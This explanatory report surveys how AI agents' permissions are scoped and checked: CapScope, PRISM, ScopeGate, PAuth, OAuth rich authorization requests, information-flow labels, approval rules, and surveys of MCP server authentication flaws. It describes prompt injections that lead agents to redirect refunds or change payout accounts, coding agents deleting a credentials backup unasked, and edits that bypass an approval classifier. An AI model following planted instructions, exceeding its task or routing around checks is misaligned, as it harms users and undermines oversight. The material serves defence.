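CapScope, a defense for coding agents, limits the permissions of each agent in a team separately. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes a team in which one agent runs a program's tests and another edits its code. An attacker plants an instruction in the test output to replace a security key in the code. The agent that reads this instruction doesn't need permission to edit code, even though the team as a whole does.

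Before any agent reads the project's files, a language model predicts which permissions the job will need, using only the user's request and the file names. The predicted permissions are the maximum for the whole team of agents. Each agent receives a subset of them, and CapScope checks the agent's calls against that subset alone.

The experiment used five small repair jobs. Bouras and colleagues planted instructions in five places, such as documentation and test output, and ran each combination three times under four kinds of permissions. This gave 75 runs of each kind:

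| Permissions | Attacks carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One set chosen for the task and shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope, with a separate set for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list made almost no difference because it blocked familiar dangers, such as deleting everything, while the attacks involved ordinary-looking changes to the project. Choosing permissions for the task helped somewhat, and dividing them among the agents helped far more without reducing the number of completed repairs. An agent attempted the attack in 34 of the CapScope runs, so the low count of successful attacks can't be explained by agents ignoring the planted text.

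Runs with CapScope took more than twice as long on average as runs without permission limits, though the average includes five runs that reached the 15-minute time limit. Agents often added to the delay by repeating a refused request. In two of the seven failed repairs, the initial prediction left out permission to edit the code that needed fixing. All three successful attacks came through an instruction file that the coding agent loads automatically. The experiment covered only one model and five Python projects, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to larger jobs.

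### Finding roles by experiment

Permissions chosen separately for every task are hard to review. *PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for a small number of reusable roles, which is closer to how companies already manage access. Like *Aletheia*, it tests whether a task needs a tool by removing the tool and running the task again.

In one example, an agent has to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. Removing the tool for reading cloud files reduced the agent's success rate from 93% to 5%, while removing the command line barely changed it. Agents had used the command line in 31% of earlier runs, so an administrator who relied on usage records might have judged it necessary.

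Testing every combination of tools would take too long, so PRISM trains a model on 512 such runs per benchmark to predict the rest. It then groups similar tasks into roles and searches for permissions that leave an attacker with little to reach. Luo and colleagues measure this as a share of the high-risk tools, which are those that can cause irreversible effects or send data out:

reachable harm = high-risk tools that an attacker can reach / all high-risk tools

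The attacker starts from the permitted tool with the widest reach. They can move from one tool to the next if the first returns something the second can use, such as an email address.

On 325 tasks from three benchmarks, PRISM cut the average number of permitted tools from 45.7 to 9.9, using about seven roles. Reachable harm fell from 100% to 15.9%. Agents completed 78.2% of tasks with PRISM and 79.4% with every tool available, a difference that could be due to chance. In a direct test with 486 planted attacks, the share that led to at least one high-risk action fell from 58.2% to 6.1%.

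These results suggest that a few well-chosen roles can remove most of the danger with little downside. But PRISM only controls which tools an agent can use, not which arguments it can give them. Luo and colleagues averaged their results over four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and much newer models may find different ways to use the tools they have.

### Weaknesses of the evidence

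Results for a single defense vary a lot between studies. Shi and colleagues report 1.0% attack success for Progent on AgentDojo, Luo and colleagues report 20.5%, and Muruaga found 0%. The studies used different models and attack cases and set Progent up differently, so each figure applies to a particular setup rather than to Progent in general. For instance, Luo and colleagues wrote rule templates for each type of task, while Shi and colleagues had a model write rules for each individual task.

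Researchers also tend to test their own systems. Progent, Bounded Agents, CapScope and PRISM all did well in tests run by the people who built them. Those people may know the best settings for their own system better than those for its rivals. Ajar is more convincing because it compares systems from several groups. It shows little sign of favoritism, since its first author helped create AC4A, the system that reduced task completion the most.

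The services in these benchmarks are simulated, and MiniScope's tasks were also synthetic. Luo and colleagues warn that their test tools return less varied results than real ones, so a role that looks sufficient in simulation may fail in real use. In a real billing system, some records are odd, the software changes, and employees find ways around refusals.

Most of the tests use fixed attacks, whereas a real attacker can study a defense and try again. However, Muruaga designed 24 attack variants with full knowledge of the defense, which blocked all except the one split across two sessions. Variants designed by outsiders would have been a better test.

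These tests hardly address short-lived credentials. The attackers manipulate an agent, but none of them steals its token and uses it from another computer, and no experiment compares a ten-minute token with a 90-day key. CreepScope's small simulation of step-by-step expiry also left out theft. The case for short lifetimes therefore depends mainly on arithmetic and incidents.

None of these studies reports a field trial or a before-and-after comparison inside a company. The closest is a customer story, Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, in which one team found that Auto mode had blocked something in roughly 10% of its session records since mid-May 2026. The team had no comparison group, and the figure doesn't show how many of the blocked actions would have caused harm. A company could learn more by giving narrower permissions to some teams before others, then recording which calls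 the limits blocked and how much legitimate work they interrupted.

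## What can an agent still do wrong inside its permissions?

An agent with permission to issue refunds can still issue the wrong one. In Ajar's tests, even a perfect list of permitted tools let through about one in six planted attacks, mostly because the attacks misused a tool the task needed. An agent can do similar damage by mistake. It can also cause harm by combining permissions that are harmless on their own, or gain new permissions while it works.

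### The right operation with the wrong arguments

Suppose the agent on ticket 311 holds a ten-minute token with the scope "refunds:create". The correct call refunds $40 on invoice 8842 to the card that paid it. If the billing system lets the caller choose the invoice, the amount and the receiving account, the same token also permits these calls:

| Call | How it might happen |
|---|---|
| Refund $400 on invoice 8842 | The agent misreads the amount |
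| Refund $40 on invoice 8843 | The agent picks the wrong invoice |
| Refund $40 on invoice 8842 to another account | Text planted in the ticket names an attacker's account |
| Refund $40 on invoice 8842 a second time | The first response is slow, so the agent tries again |

All four calls pass OAuth's checks because a scope limits the operation but not its arguments. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) simulated calls that kept the permitted operation but changed the amount or recipient, and all of them would have passed a scope check.

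A spending limit reduces the loss from a wrong payment but doesn't ensure that payments are correct. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a company that caps its agents at $500 per transaction. If a user tells an agent to pay $100, the agent could still pay $499 without exceeding the cap, even though the user didn't agree to that amount.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example of harm without an attacker. Four coding agents received a casual request to tidy a folder of five files: two project files, two junk files and a backup of credentials. Three of the four deleted the backup. The agents had permission to delete any file in the folder. To narrow that permission, someone would have had to identify the junk first, which was the agent's job. One scenario can't show how often this happens, but it happened with more than one product.

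### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), the source of the term "confused deputy", describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there. The billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

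The compiler held authority from both Tymshare and the customer, and it could not specify which it was using. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and authorize its use. The customer would have needed a capability for the billing file to direct the debugging output there.

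A support agent is in a similar position when it takes an invoice number from a customer's message and uses the company's authority to refund it. With capabilities, the billing system could give the agent a reference that works only for a refund on invoice 8842. An attacker could still write another invoice number in the ticket, but the agent could not use that number to issue a refund.

Developers usually build agents with frameworks, which are libraries of ready-made code. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited public versions of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers limit which tools an agent can call, but by default none checks the argument values against a policy before running the call. They may check that an account number has the right format, but not that the company has approved the account. Developers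 can add such a check themselves, and Stripe's remote MCP server, which the audit didn't cover, may have its own. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an independent study of agents that delegate to one another, reached the same conclusion about LangChain and LangGraph.

To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic fed LangChain a fixed instruction to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. The framework carried it out against a simulated payment system. Mellafe Zuvic then sent the same call through ScopeGate, a program that makes four checks before a tool runs:

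1. The company's policy lists the tool.
2. Each restricted argument, such as the account, is on its list of approved values.
3. Any amount of money is an ordinary number between zero and the limit.
4. Where the policy requires it, the request carries an identifier that lets the service recognize a repeat.

ScopeGate refused the call because the attacker's account was not on the list. It also refuses whenever a check produces an error. The policy must come from people or systems that the model can't influence.

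Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate, a system he developed himself. It blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and allowed all 10 harmless calls. An attacking model then had 40 tries, with the reason for each refusal as feedback, and ScopeGate blocked all 29 of its unauthorized calls. An earlier version had let through an amount of "NaN" ("not a number"), because computers treat "NaN is greater than the limit" as false. ScopeGate checks each argument separately, so it could allow a refund that pairs an approved invoice with the wrong approved account.

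The lack of a default check matters more with cheaper models. In a related test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic planted instructions that presented an unauthorized action as part of the user's task. The 12 models priced for high-volume work attempted the action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. The flagships varied widely, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which never attempted it, to some that often did. A company that chooses a cheap model to handle thousands of tickets may therefore need argument checks most.

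### Harmless permissions that combine into a leak

The support agent may need to read customer records and send email. Together, these permissions let it email the records to a stranger, and both calls would pass the token checks.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, show that a list of permitted operations can't express a rule against such a pair. Suppose a company wants to allow an agent to read private data or to publish externally, but not both. The acceptable sets of permissions are:

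{ }, {read}, {publish}

If a list of allowed permissions lets an agent hold "read" alone or "publish" alone, it also lets the agent hold both. To prevent that combination, the company needs a rule about the agent's whole set of permissions, including those it already holds.

The combination can also arise across two agents. Suppose a support agent can read customer records and write case notes, while a newsletter agent can read case notes and send external email. Neither holds both dangerous permissions, but the first can copy a record into a note and the second can email it out. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to find such paths before anyone deploys the agents. The method draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second can read, or if the two can exchange messages, provided the resources involved are far enough apart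 in the company.

Parisel measures the distance between actions on two different resources as

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the smallest part of the company that contains both resources, and F runs from 1 for ordinary resources to 2 for the most sensitive. For two highly sensitive resources in different divisions, D is 0 and F is 2, so the distance is 1. If the same two resources belonged to one division, D would be 1 and the distance would fall to 1/4. The company sets a threshold, and the arrows that meet it mark the pairs of agents to examine first.

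The method can also reveal an agent that has no access to sensitive data but can approve someone else's access. It shows only what could happen. Parisel illustrates it with an invented company, so nobody yet knows how many false alarms it would raise in a real one.

### Resources the agent gains while it works

An agent's authority can grow during a task even if its token never changes. Zhu and Wang describe an agent that is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only cloud computer. The agent orders it from the right provider, pays the right price and gets a valid receipt, but the machine comes with an administrator credential and access to outside networks. The purchase passes every check, yet it gives the agent powers that nobody meant to grant.

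A budget can fail to stop an agent from acquiring more resources than the company allows. If the company allows one extra worker program and the provider offers free accounts, an agent can sign up under four names and get four workers without spending anything. Refunding a purchase may not help either, because the credential that came with it can still work after the money is returned.

Zhu and Wang would put a broker between the provider and the agent:

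1. The agent proposes a purchase or a new account, and the broker reserves any budget it needs.
2. The broker places the order.
3. The broker holds whatever the provider returns in quarantine, where the agent can't use it.
4. A separate program reads the provider's own records to find out what the new resource can do.
5. The broker compares those powers, together with everything the agent already holds, against the task's limits.
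6. If they fit, the agent receives a reference that works only through the broker. It never receives the credential itself.

Some cloud platforms already require separate permissions for parts of this decision. AWS, for example, requires one permission to launch a machine and another to attach a particular role to it, so a company can grant the first without the second.

Zhu and Wang tested the design on event sequences they scripted themselves. The design accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In 18 further cases that could start a program on a test machine, both harmless cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe ones started anything unauthorized. The design works only if the provider's records describe the resource accurately and every purchase and later use passes through the broker. An agent with a company card and an ordinary web browser could bypass the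 broker.

### Can OAuth carry exact permissions?

Engineers disagree about whether to extend OAuth or replace the scope as the basic unit of permission. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, finds that OAuth 2.1 works well when an agent operates inside one organization and a person is present. Its example is an assistant that queries the company's customer database, updates a project tool and searches internal documents. It finds OAuth less suitable when an agent crosses between organizations, continues after the user has left, or serves several people with different permissions in one shared conversation.

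South proposes building on existing standards, partly because separate systems from each vendor would multiply security flaws. South also suggests credentials that work for a fixed number of operations. A credential valid for only one refund would prevent the repeated refund in the first table, but a ten-minute lifetime would not.

OAuth can already carry exact values through an extension that the Internet Engineering Task Force published as a proposed standard in May 2023. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define a field called "authorization_details", which the client can send instead of a scope or alongside one. Their main example is a payment of €123.50 to a named merchant's bank account. For ticket 311, the field might contain:

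```json
{
  "type": "refund",
  "actions": ["create"],
  "locations": ["billing.example.com/mcp"],
  "identifier": "invoice-8842",
  "amount": { "currency": "USD", "value": "40.00" }
}
```

The authorization server shows these details to the employee and attaches them to the token. The billing system can then refuse a $400 refund, or a refund on invoice 8843.

Developers have to write such requests carefully, because each object covers every combination of the values it lists. An object that lists the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "contacts" and "photos" covers all four combinations. A client that wants only to read contacts and write photos must send two objects.

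Each service also has to define its own types, and authorization servers must reject any they don't recognize. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that no standard method can compare two arbitrary requests. If an agent may refund up to $200 and asks for a token limited to $40, the server needs rules specific to that billing system to determine that the $40 permission is narrower. Agents that pass narrowed permissions to other agents depend on this comparison. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft standard, would let clients look up a service's types and learn which details a rejected request lacked.

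Sharma and colleagues argue that scopes are the wrong unit of permission, however finely a company divides them. A billing system with 10,000 invoices and ten refund limits would need 100,000 scopes to cover every pair. Rich Authorization Requests avoid this, but for a task such as "pay a quarter of my credit card balance", the client can't specify the amount until the agent has looked up the balance. A task with many dependent steps would need many approvals.

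This objection is weak for ticket 311, because the agent can read the ticket and the invoice, learn the amount, and then ask the employee to approve one exact refund. It is stronger for long tasks in which each step determines the next. South's paper concedes part of the objection by proposing that users approve a goal in plain language and that software translate the goal into specific permissions.

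### How PAuth checks a payment

PAuth, the system that Sharma and colleagues built, treats the user's request itself as the authorization. In their main example, a user asks an agent to check the balance on a Citi credit card and, if it is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from a Chase bank account.

1. The user signs the text of the request, so the agent can't alter it, and both banks receive a copy.
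2. A language model on each bank's server translates the request into a short program. The server checks that the program uses only a limited set of instructions.
3. Ordinary software extracts the parts of the program that determine the call this bank should expect. The result is called a slice. Chase's slice specifies a transfer to the Citi account of balance ÷ 4, on condition that balance > 1,000.
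4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope", which records both the value and how Citi produced it.
5. The agent sends the transfer request to Chase together with the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 > 1,000 and calculates 1,200 ÷ 4 = 300.

Chase makes the transfer if the agent requests $300 to the Citi account. If the agent requests $301 or names another recipient, Chase refers the request to the user with the exact amount and recipient. The agent can't claim a false balance because it can't forge Citi's signature. No model takes part in the final check, so text planted in a web page can't influence it.

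Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on AuthBench, a set of 100 ordinary tasks built by extending AgentDojo. They also prepared 634 bad calls, which changed an amount or recipient, used a tool the task didn't need, or skipped a condition such as a budget limit.

| Wording of the tasks | Tasks completed without asking the user | Bad calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten to include every detail | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
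| As originally written | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

The results were the same on a second platform, where the services ran as separate MCP servers. PAuth could spare users many prompts, since 44 of the tasks need at least three tool calls and 26 need at least five. But a "stopped" call is one that PAuth would ask the user about, and the user might still approve it. The researchers wrote the bad calls in advance, so the test doesn't show how PAuth would fare against an attacker who adapts to it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists resistance to such attackers among nine properties that an authorization benchmark should measure.

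Yan and colleagues also gave the name AuthBench to their terminal tasks, described earlier, but scores on the two benchmarks can't be compared.

### What PAuth assumes

PAuth needs a complete and unambiguous request. In one original task, the agent must check and update the user's rent payment, and the rewritten version adds that the rent should be 1,200. PAuth lets the agent look up a missing value like this and propose a new version of the request, with the added value highlighted for the user to confirm. A manipulated agent could insert the wrong value, so the design relies on users reviewing every request carefully. Consent fatigue remains a risk, although reading one full sentence is easier than judging a stream of separate prompts.

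This problem would come up constantly in support work. "Resolve ticket 311" doesn't specify an invoice or amount, so the employee would have to confirm a more specific version, such as "refund $40 on invoice 8842 to the card used to pay it". Once the employee has to do that, PAuth offers little more than a Rich Authorization Request would.

PAuth also needs every participating service to run a language model that translates requests correctly. In the tests, translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task, depending on the model, and each server adds its own translation cost. Sharma and colleagues argue that a translation error will nearly always cause an unnecessary prompt, because a bad call would have to match the mistaken slice exactly to be allowed. That argument is convincing for a call containing an attacker's account number, but less convincing if the agent and the server misread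 the same phrase in the same way, since the wrong payment would then match the wrong slice.

The prototype also sends the full text of the user's request to every connected server, so a bank could learn what the user wants to buy, whom they plan to email and why. Sharma and colleagues consider this unavoidable, since a server can't check an agent's actions against a task it hasn't received. A company that handles confidential customer requests may not accept this.

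The last obstacle is adoption. Services can add PAuth one at a time, but those without it don't check the agent's calls. A company could set up a credential broker that runs PAuth's checks for them, but an attacker who takes over the broker can bypass those checks. Services must also keep sessions separate, or an agent could repeat in one session a call that the user authorized in another.

### What information-flow control adds

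Information-flow control restricts where data can go. A system labels each piece of data and carries the labels forward whenever a program combines or copies it. Parisel traces the idea to Denning, who showed that such policies can take the form of an ordered set of security classes. If L(x) is the label of x, then the label of anything made from x and y is

L(x) ⊔ L(y)

where ⊔ gives the least restrictive label that still respects both. A message may go to a recipient only if the policy lets data with that label reach them.

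If the support agent reads one customer's record and drafts an email from it, the draft inherits the label "private to this customer". The agent can then send the draft to that customer but not to an outside address. It keeps its permissions to read records and send email, and the system blocks only the harmful combination. Labels can also mark data from untrusted sources, so a rule could prevent the agent from sending a refund to an account number that appeared only in a customer's message.

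CaMeL and another research system, FIDES, apply policies of this kind to agents. These policies can restrict what an agent sends based on what it has read, which a scoped token doesn't do, but a correctly labeled amount can still be wrong. If the agent copies $400 from a trusted invoice when the customer is owed $40, the amount is still labeled "trusted".

Labels can also block legitimate work. A language model mixes everything it reads, so once it has read private or untrusted data, a cautious system may have to treat all its later output as private or untrusted too. CaMeL refused many legitimate calls in Ajar's tests. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) adds that researchers have not yet tested designs that separate instructions from data in software repositories, where documentation often contains commands that an agent should run. It recommends combining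 permissions derived from the task, checks while the agent works, and a short-lived credential for each operation.

### When a person should approve

A person can catch a refund that is wrong even though it satisfies every rule, but can't review every action an agent takes. South describes a marketing agent that receives one instruction to improve an advertising campaign and makes hundreds of changes within seconds. The paper suggests letting routine actions through automatically and asking a person about unusual ones. Irreversible actions are good candidates for human review because the company can't correct a mistake afterwards.

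The employee may have left by the time the agent needs an answer. A standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) sends the request to the employee's phone or another trusted device. The request can include a short description of the action, and the agent can continue with other work while it waits.

Payments have further safeguards. FAPI, a stricter version of OAuth for banking and similar services, requires a record of consent and sender-constrained tokens, which are much harder to use if stolen. But it doesn't check whether the agent chose the right amount. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's instruction in one signed document and their approval of the specific purchase in another. If the user has authorized purchases in advance, the agent may create the second document itself when the purchase exactly matches the user's conditions, so those conditions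 have to replace human review.

An approval rule must also cover every route to the same result. Tu and Tu cite an outside test of Claude Code's auto mode in which the classifier did not examine 36.8% of actions. For example, an agent could edit a file directly instead of running a command that would have triggered a check. A rule that requires approval for refunds in the billing system would also miss refunds that an agent issued through the payment processor.

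For ticket 311, the company could let the agent read the invoice freely but require approval for any refund above $40 or to a new account. The approval request should take the amount and recipient from the pending call, because a manipulated agent could describe one refund and send another.

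## How widely are these controls used, and how well are they built?

There is no good count of how many companies give their agents narrow, expiring permissions. Researchers have instead measured whether MCP servers on the public internet require credentials and whether their OAuth logins are secure, because they can see both from outside. Surveys, mostly by security vendors, give a rougher idea of what happens inside companies.

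### MCP servers on the public internet

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) is the largest measurement, by a team led by Fudan University in China. The researchers searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet-connected machines, for text typical of MCP servers and found 28,715 candidates. They sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. They checked 100 of these by hand, and 99 were MCP servers.

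| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

A server with no authentication accepts tool calls from anyone who finds it. Most of the unauthenticated servers that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations and didn't appear to hold sensitive data, so the 40.55% doesn't measure how many companies were leaking records. But one server, a customer database meant for internal use, let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

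The researchers also counted each combination of internet address and port as a separate server, so a company running ten copies of one server could count ten times in the percentages. They later examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers more closely and found that 387 were redundant.

### Flaws in the OAuth servers

Zhou and colleagues next tested how well the OAuth servers were built. They started with those 1,118 servers because each advertised Dynamic Client Registration (automatic registration), while the others would have needed manual setup. They dropped the 387 redundant servers, 316 behind strict company access controls, 207 that failed to connect or run, 50 that didn't actually support automatic registration, 32 that required no authentication, and 7 that completed the login without any user interaction. That left 119 servers to test.

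All 119 had at least one flaw. The paper reports 325 flaws in total, although its counts for the nine types add up to 335.

| Flaw | Servers affected | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can register a client with any redirect address | 114 | Have a victim's authorization code sent to the attacker's site |
| PKCE is optional or weak | 81 | Exchange an intercepted code without the secret verifier |
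| The consent page doesn't show the redirect address | 72 | Get a user to approve a login that sends the code to a malicious program on their computer |
| The server checks redirect addresses loosely | 28 | Replace the genuine address with another |
| The server accepts client identifiers that nobody registered | 12 | Impersonate a familiar application on the consent page |
| The MCP server omits PKCE when it logs in to an outside service | 12 | Exchange a code intercepted during that login |
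| The MCP server doesn't protect the routing data it sends through an outside login | 7 | Change the data so that the code goes elsewhere |
| Authorization codes work more than once | 6 | Use a stolen code again to get more tokens |
| The random value that ties a response to its request is missing or predictable | 3 | Trick a client into completing a login that the attacker started |

The most common flaw lets an attacker register a client and have codes sent to their own site without anyone's approval, which makes consent phishing easier.

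Flaws can also combine. One server let AI tools create, edit and delete documents in a company workspace. It accepted a redirect address that an attacker had substituted and didn't require PKCE, so the attacker could take over a user's account by getting the user to approve a doctored link.

All 119 servers tested had a flaw, which is serious but less alarming than it sounds. The researchers selected only servers that offered automatic registration, and 114 failed partly because they accepted any redirect address from a stranger. That is largely a weakness of the registration method, which MCP's maintainers deprecated two months after the study. The result may not apply to the 1,310 OAuth servers that didn't advertise automatic registration. The 316 servers behind company access controls are closer to what a large company would run, and they may also be better protected. The researchers confirmed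 each flaw by hand but did not take over real users' accounts, and many of the attacks need a user to click a link and approve.

The PKCE result is harder to excuse, since MCP requires clients to use PKCE, and PKCE only works if the server enforces it. But ordinary OAuth services have similar problems. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of 100 OAuth providers, in which 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed and 43% of those that supported PKCE let an attacker weaken or remove it.

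### Why another study found far less OAuth

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, August 2026) reports that 380 of 414 audited MCP servers, or 91.8%, lacked OAuth. The equivalent figure in the Fudan data is about 70%, which includes both servers with static keys and those with no authentication.

The main reason for the gap is how Padilla chose the servers. He collected candidates from eleven sources, including software registries, MCP directories and internet scanners, and confirmed 640 servers over four runs in July 2026. His program confirmed a server only if it replied successfully to an opening message sent without credentials. He excluded servers that returned an authentication error from the later tests. A server that follows MCP's OAuth procedure normally refuses a request without a token, so most properly protected servers could not enter the sample. The 91.8% therefore describes servers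 that were already fairly open and is a poor estimate of how common OAuth is.

Some of the 380 servers without OAuth still had some protection, from static tokens or API keys. In the one run where Padilla checked whether servers let anyone call their tools, 106 of 464 (23%) did. That is well below the Fudan figure of 40.55%, but the samples are too different for the comparison to show a trend.

Many of these servers were probably experiments, because 193 of the 464 confirmed on 21 July were gone three days later. Still, some were dangerous while they were online. Across the 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that required no authentication and whose names or descriptions suggested they could run operating system commands. He worked alone and verified the reported vulnerabilities himself, so others should repeat the audit before anyone relies on the exact numbers.

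Both studies cover only servers that outsiders can reach, and neither reports how narrow the servers' scopes were or how long their tokens lasted.

### What companies report

1Password, which sells password and credential management, surveyed 1,000 full-time employees at US companies with at least 250 staff between 26 May and 3 June 2026. Half worked in IT or security and half in software development. Atwell (2026) reports in *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* that 40% of the developers gave agents persistent access, which continues after the task is complete. Of all respondents, 27% said their company had suffered a security incident or breach from "overprivileged" non-human identities, as did 33% of developers who use agents.

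Non-human identities include ordinary service accounts and API keys, so many of these incidents may not have involved agents. The figures also depend on what each employee knew or remembered, and several employees may have described the same company.

Token Security, which sells tools for controlling agents' access, examined its customers' systems instead of surveying people. Its report, *The Agentic Pulse*, found that 51% of the external actions configured for "agentic chatbots" used hard-coded credentials, which are fixed keys entered in a chatbot's settings, instead of OAuth. These chatbots, such as custom versions of ChatGPT, can use company systems. Employees had never used 65.4% of the chatbots after creating them, but the chatbots' access remained active. The report doesn't give the number of customers or chatbots. The 51% figure also covers only a minority of agents, because 68.6%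 of the agents in customers' systems ran on employees' own computers.

Material Security, which sells tools for managing OAuth grants, surveyed 45 security leaders. *Automating OAuth Grant Management* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in April that 45% of them were neglecting the management of OAuth applications and 33% relied on manual processes. Even if Material had chosen the respondents at random, the margin of error on the 45% would be about 15 percentage points either way.

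Material Security's *The Access You Forgot You Granted* (2026) examined 22,332 OAuth applications connected to the Google Workspace accounts of 21 customers. Nobody had used 47.2% of the applications in the past 90 days, but their access still worked. There were 1,064 applications with no active users left, because employees had left the company, changed jobs or stopped using the tool, and 463 of these still held permissions that Google classes as sensitive or restricted, such as full access to email. Only 356 of the applications fell into Material's public AI and automation category, so the totals mostly describe conventional software. Even so, they show that a company can adopt OAuth and still have credentials that last for years.

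All three companies profit if customers worry about agents' access, and each chose which results to publish. Even if broad permissions are linked to more incidents, that wouldn't show how many incidents narrower permissions would prevent. Companies that give agents broad access may also run more agents or connect them to more systems, and either could lead to more incidents. Companies with better logs may also notice more incidents.

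Independent figures are scarce. The closest come from a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. According to ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates*, 92% of organizations in the survey did not replace machine credentials on a 90-day cycle. The 92% probably includes some that replaced most of their credentials, because only 59% replaced fewer than half each quarter and 15% didn't know their rate. No more than 40% of organizations used any single safeguard for agents, such as human approval or isolation from other systems. ITPro doesn't give the number of respondents.

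### Why adoption lags

A fixed key is often the quickest way to get an agent working. Itamar Apelblat, chief executive of Token Security, says in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* that the people who set up agents are often business users who know passwords and API keys but not OAuth. In 1Password's survey, 65% of developers said their company expected or encouraged them to use agents, but only 33% said they had a secure way to do so.

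According to Padilla, the standard command for creating a new MCP server produces a web server with no authentication unless the developer adds it. He points out that MCP's designers first built it for programs on the same computer, where the operating system restricts access, and added web connections later. He recommends turning authentication on by default, so that developers would have to turn it off if they didn't want it.

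Even a careful company can grant only the scopes that a vendor offers. Material Security's *Taming OAuth Sprawl* describes an application that scans email for receipts. If it requests Google's full mail scope, the user must either grant access to the whole mailbox or not use the application, because no scope covers only messages labeled "receipt". Developers also tend to request every permission they might need for future features. MiniScope's audit found that some connectors for ChatGPT and Claude requested more permissions than their own tools used.

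Someone has to be responsible for removing access that agents don't need, and companies often haven't decided who. When 1Password asked who is held accountable for an agent's actions, 24% of respondents named team or department leaders, 19% the person using the agent, 17% company leadership, 13% the security team and 5% the agent itself. 65% thought someone else should be. In Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, 1Password's Jason Meller argues that whoever authorized the access should be accountable. This rule is workable because an authorization server or credential broker can record who approved each grant, but it doesn't help with agents the company doesn't know about. A Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026 found that 82% of enterprises had such agents, though Token Security paid for the survey and helped write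 the questions.

Companies also fear that expiring credentials will disrupt their systems, and they have some reason to. In 1Password's survey, 38% of respondents reported outages, delays or other disruption from credential problems such as expiry, more than the 27% who reported an incident from excessive permissions. One network administrator described a major outage after an agent's credential expired unnoticed. The outage took a long time to trace because the company kept almost no logs of non-human accounts. SANS found that fear of disruption leads teams to leave powerful keys unchanged for months or years.

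But such outages partly result from long lifetimes. If a key expires once a year and an employee has to replace it by hand, it is easy to forget. A client that renews its token every ten minutes has to do so automatically, and the company will discover a broken renewal process on the first day.

### What official guidance asks for

On 1 May 2026, CISA and five other national agencies released the most direct guidance. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published by the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security center (ASD's ACSC), advises organizations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It calls for strict least privilege and warns against keys that never change or that several agents share. CyberScoop reports that the agencies also recommend short-lived credentials, a cryptographically verified identity for each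 agent, and human approval of high-impact actions, with the system's designers rather than the agent deciding which actions need approval.

One scenario in the guidance closely resembles ticket 311. A company gives its support agent broad access at start-up and adds an outside scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges. An attacker takes over the component. Because the agent relies on earlier permission checks, the attacker can use account functions that should require a new check each time, then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The billing system should therefore check authorization on every request.

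ASD's ACSC and its partners also say organizations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. But in 1Password's survey, 71% of respondents said agents could access sensitive data, such as customer information or personnel records. An agent that issues refunds from customer accounts would be hard to reconcile with the agencies' advice, even if its token were narrowly scoped.

NIST puts more emphasis on using existing standards well. Its blog post recommends giving each agent its own identifier, tied to the person or system operating it, and tightly scoped tokens that work with only one service. It also recommends short-lived credentials for agents that exist only briefly. For agents on employees' computers, it suggests a sandbox, which limits what the agent can reach. NIST's advice is more cautious about relying on human approval than the joint guidance. NIST compares frequent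 prompts to attacks that flood people with login notifications until they approve one. A company that follows both should therefore reserve approval for a small number of high-impact actions.

NIST's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) proposed a one-hour limit on access tokens, but the limit is not yet final. Public comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST still described the document as a draft in its August post.
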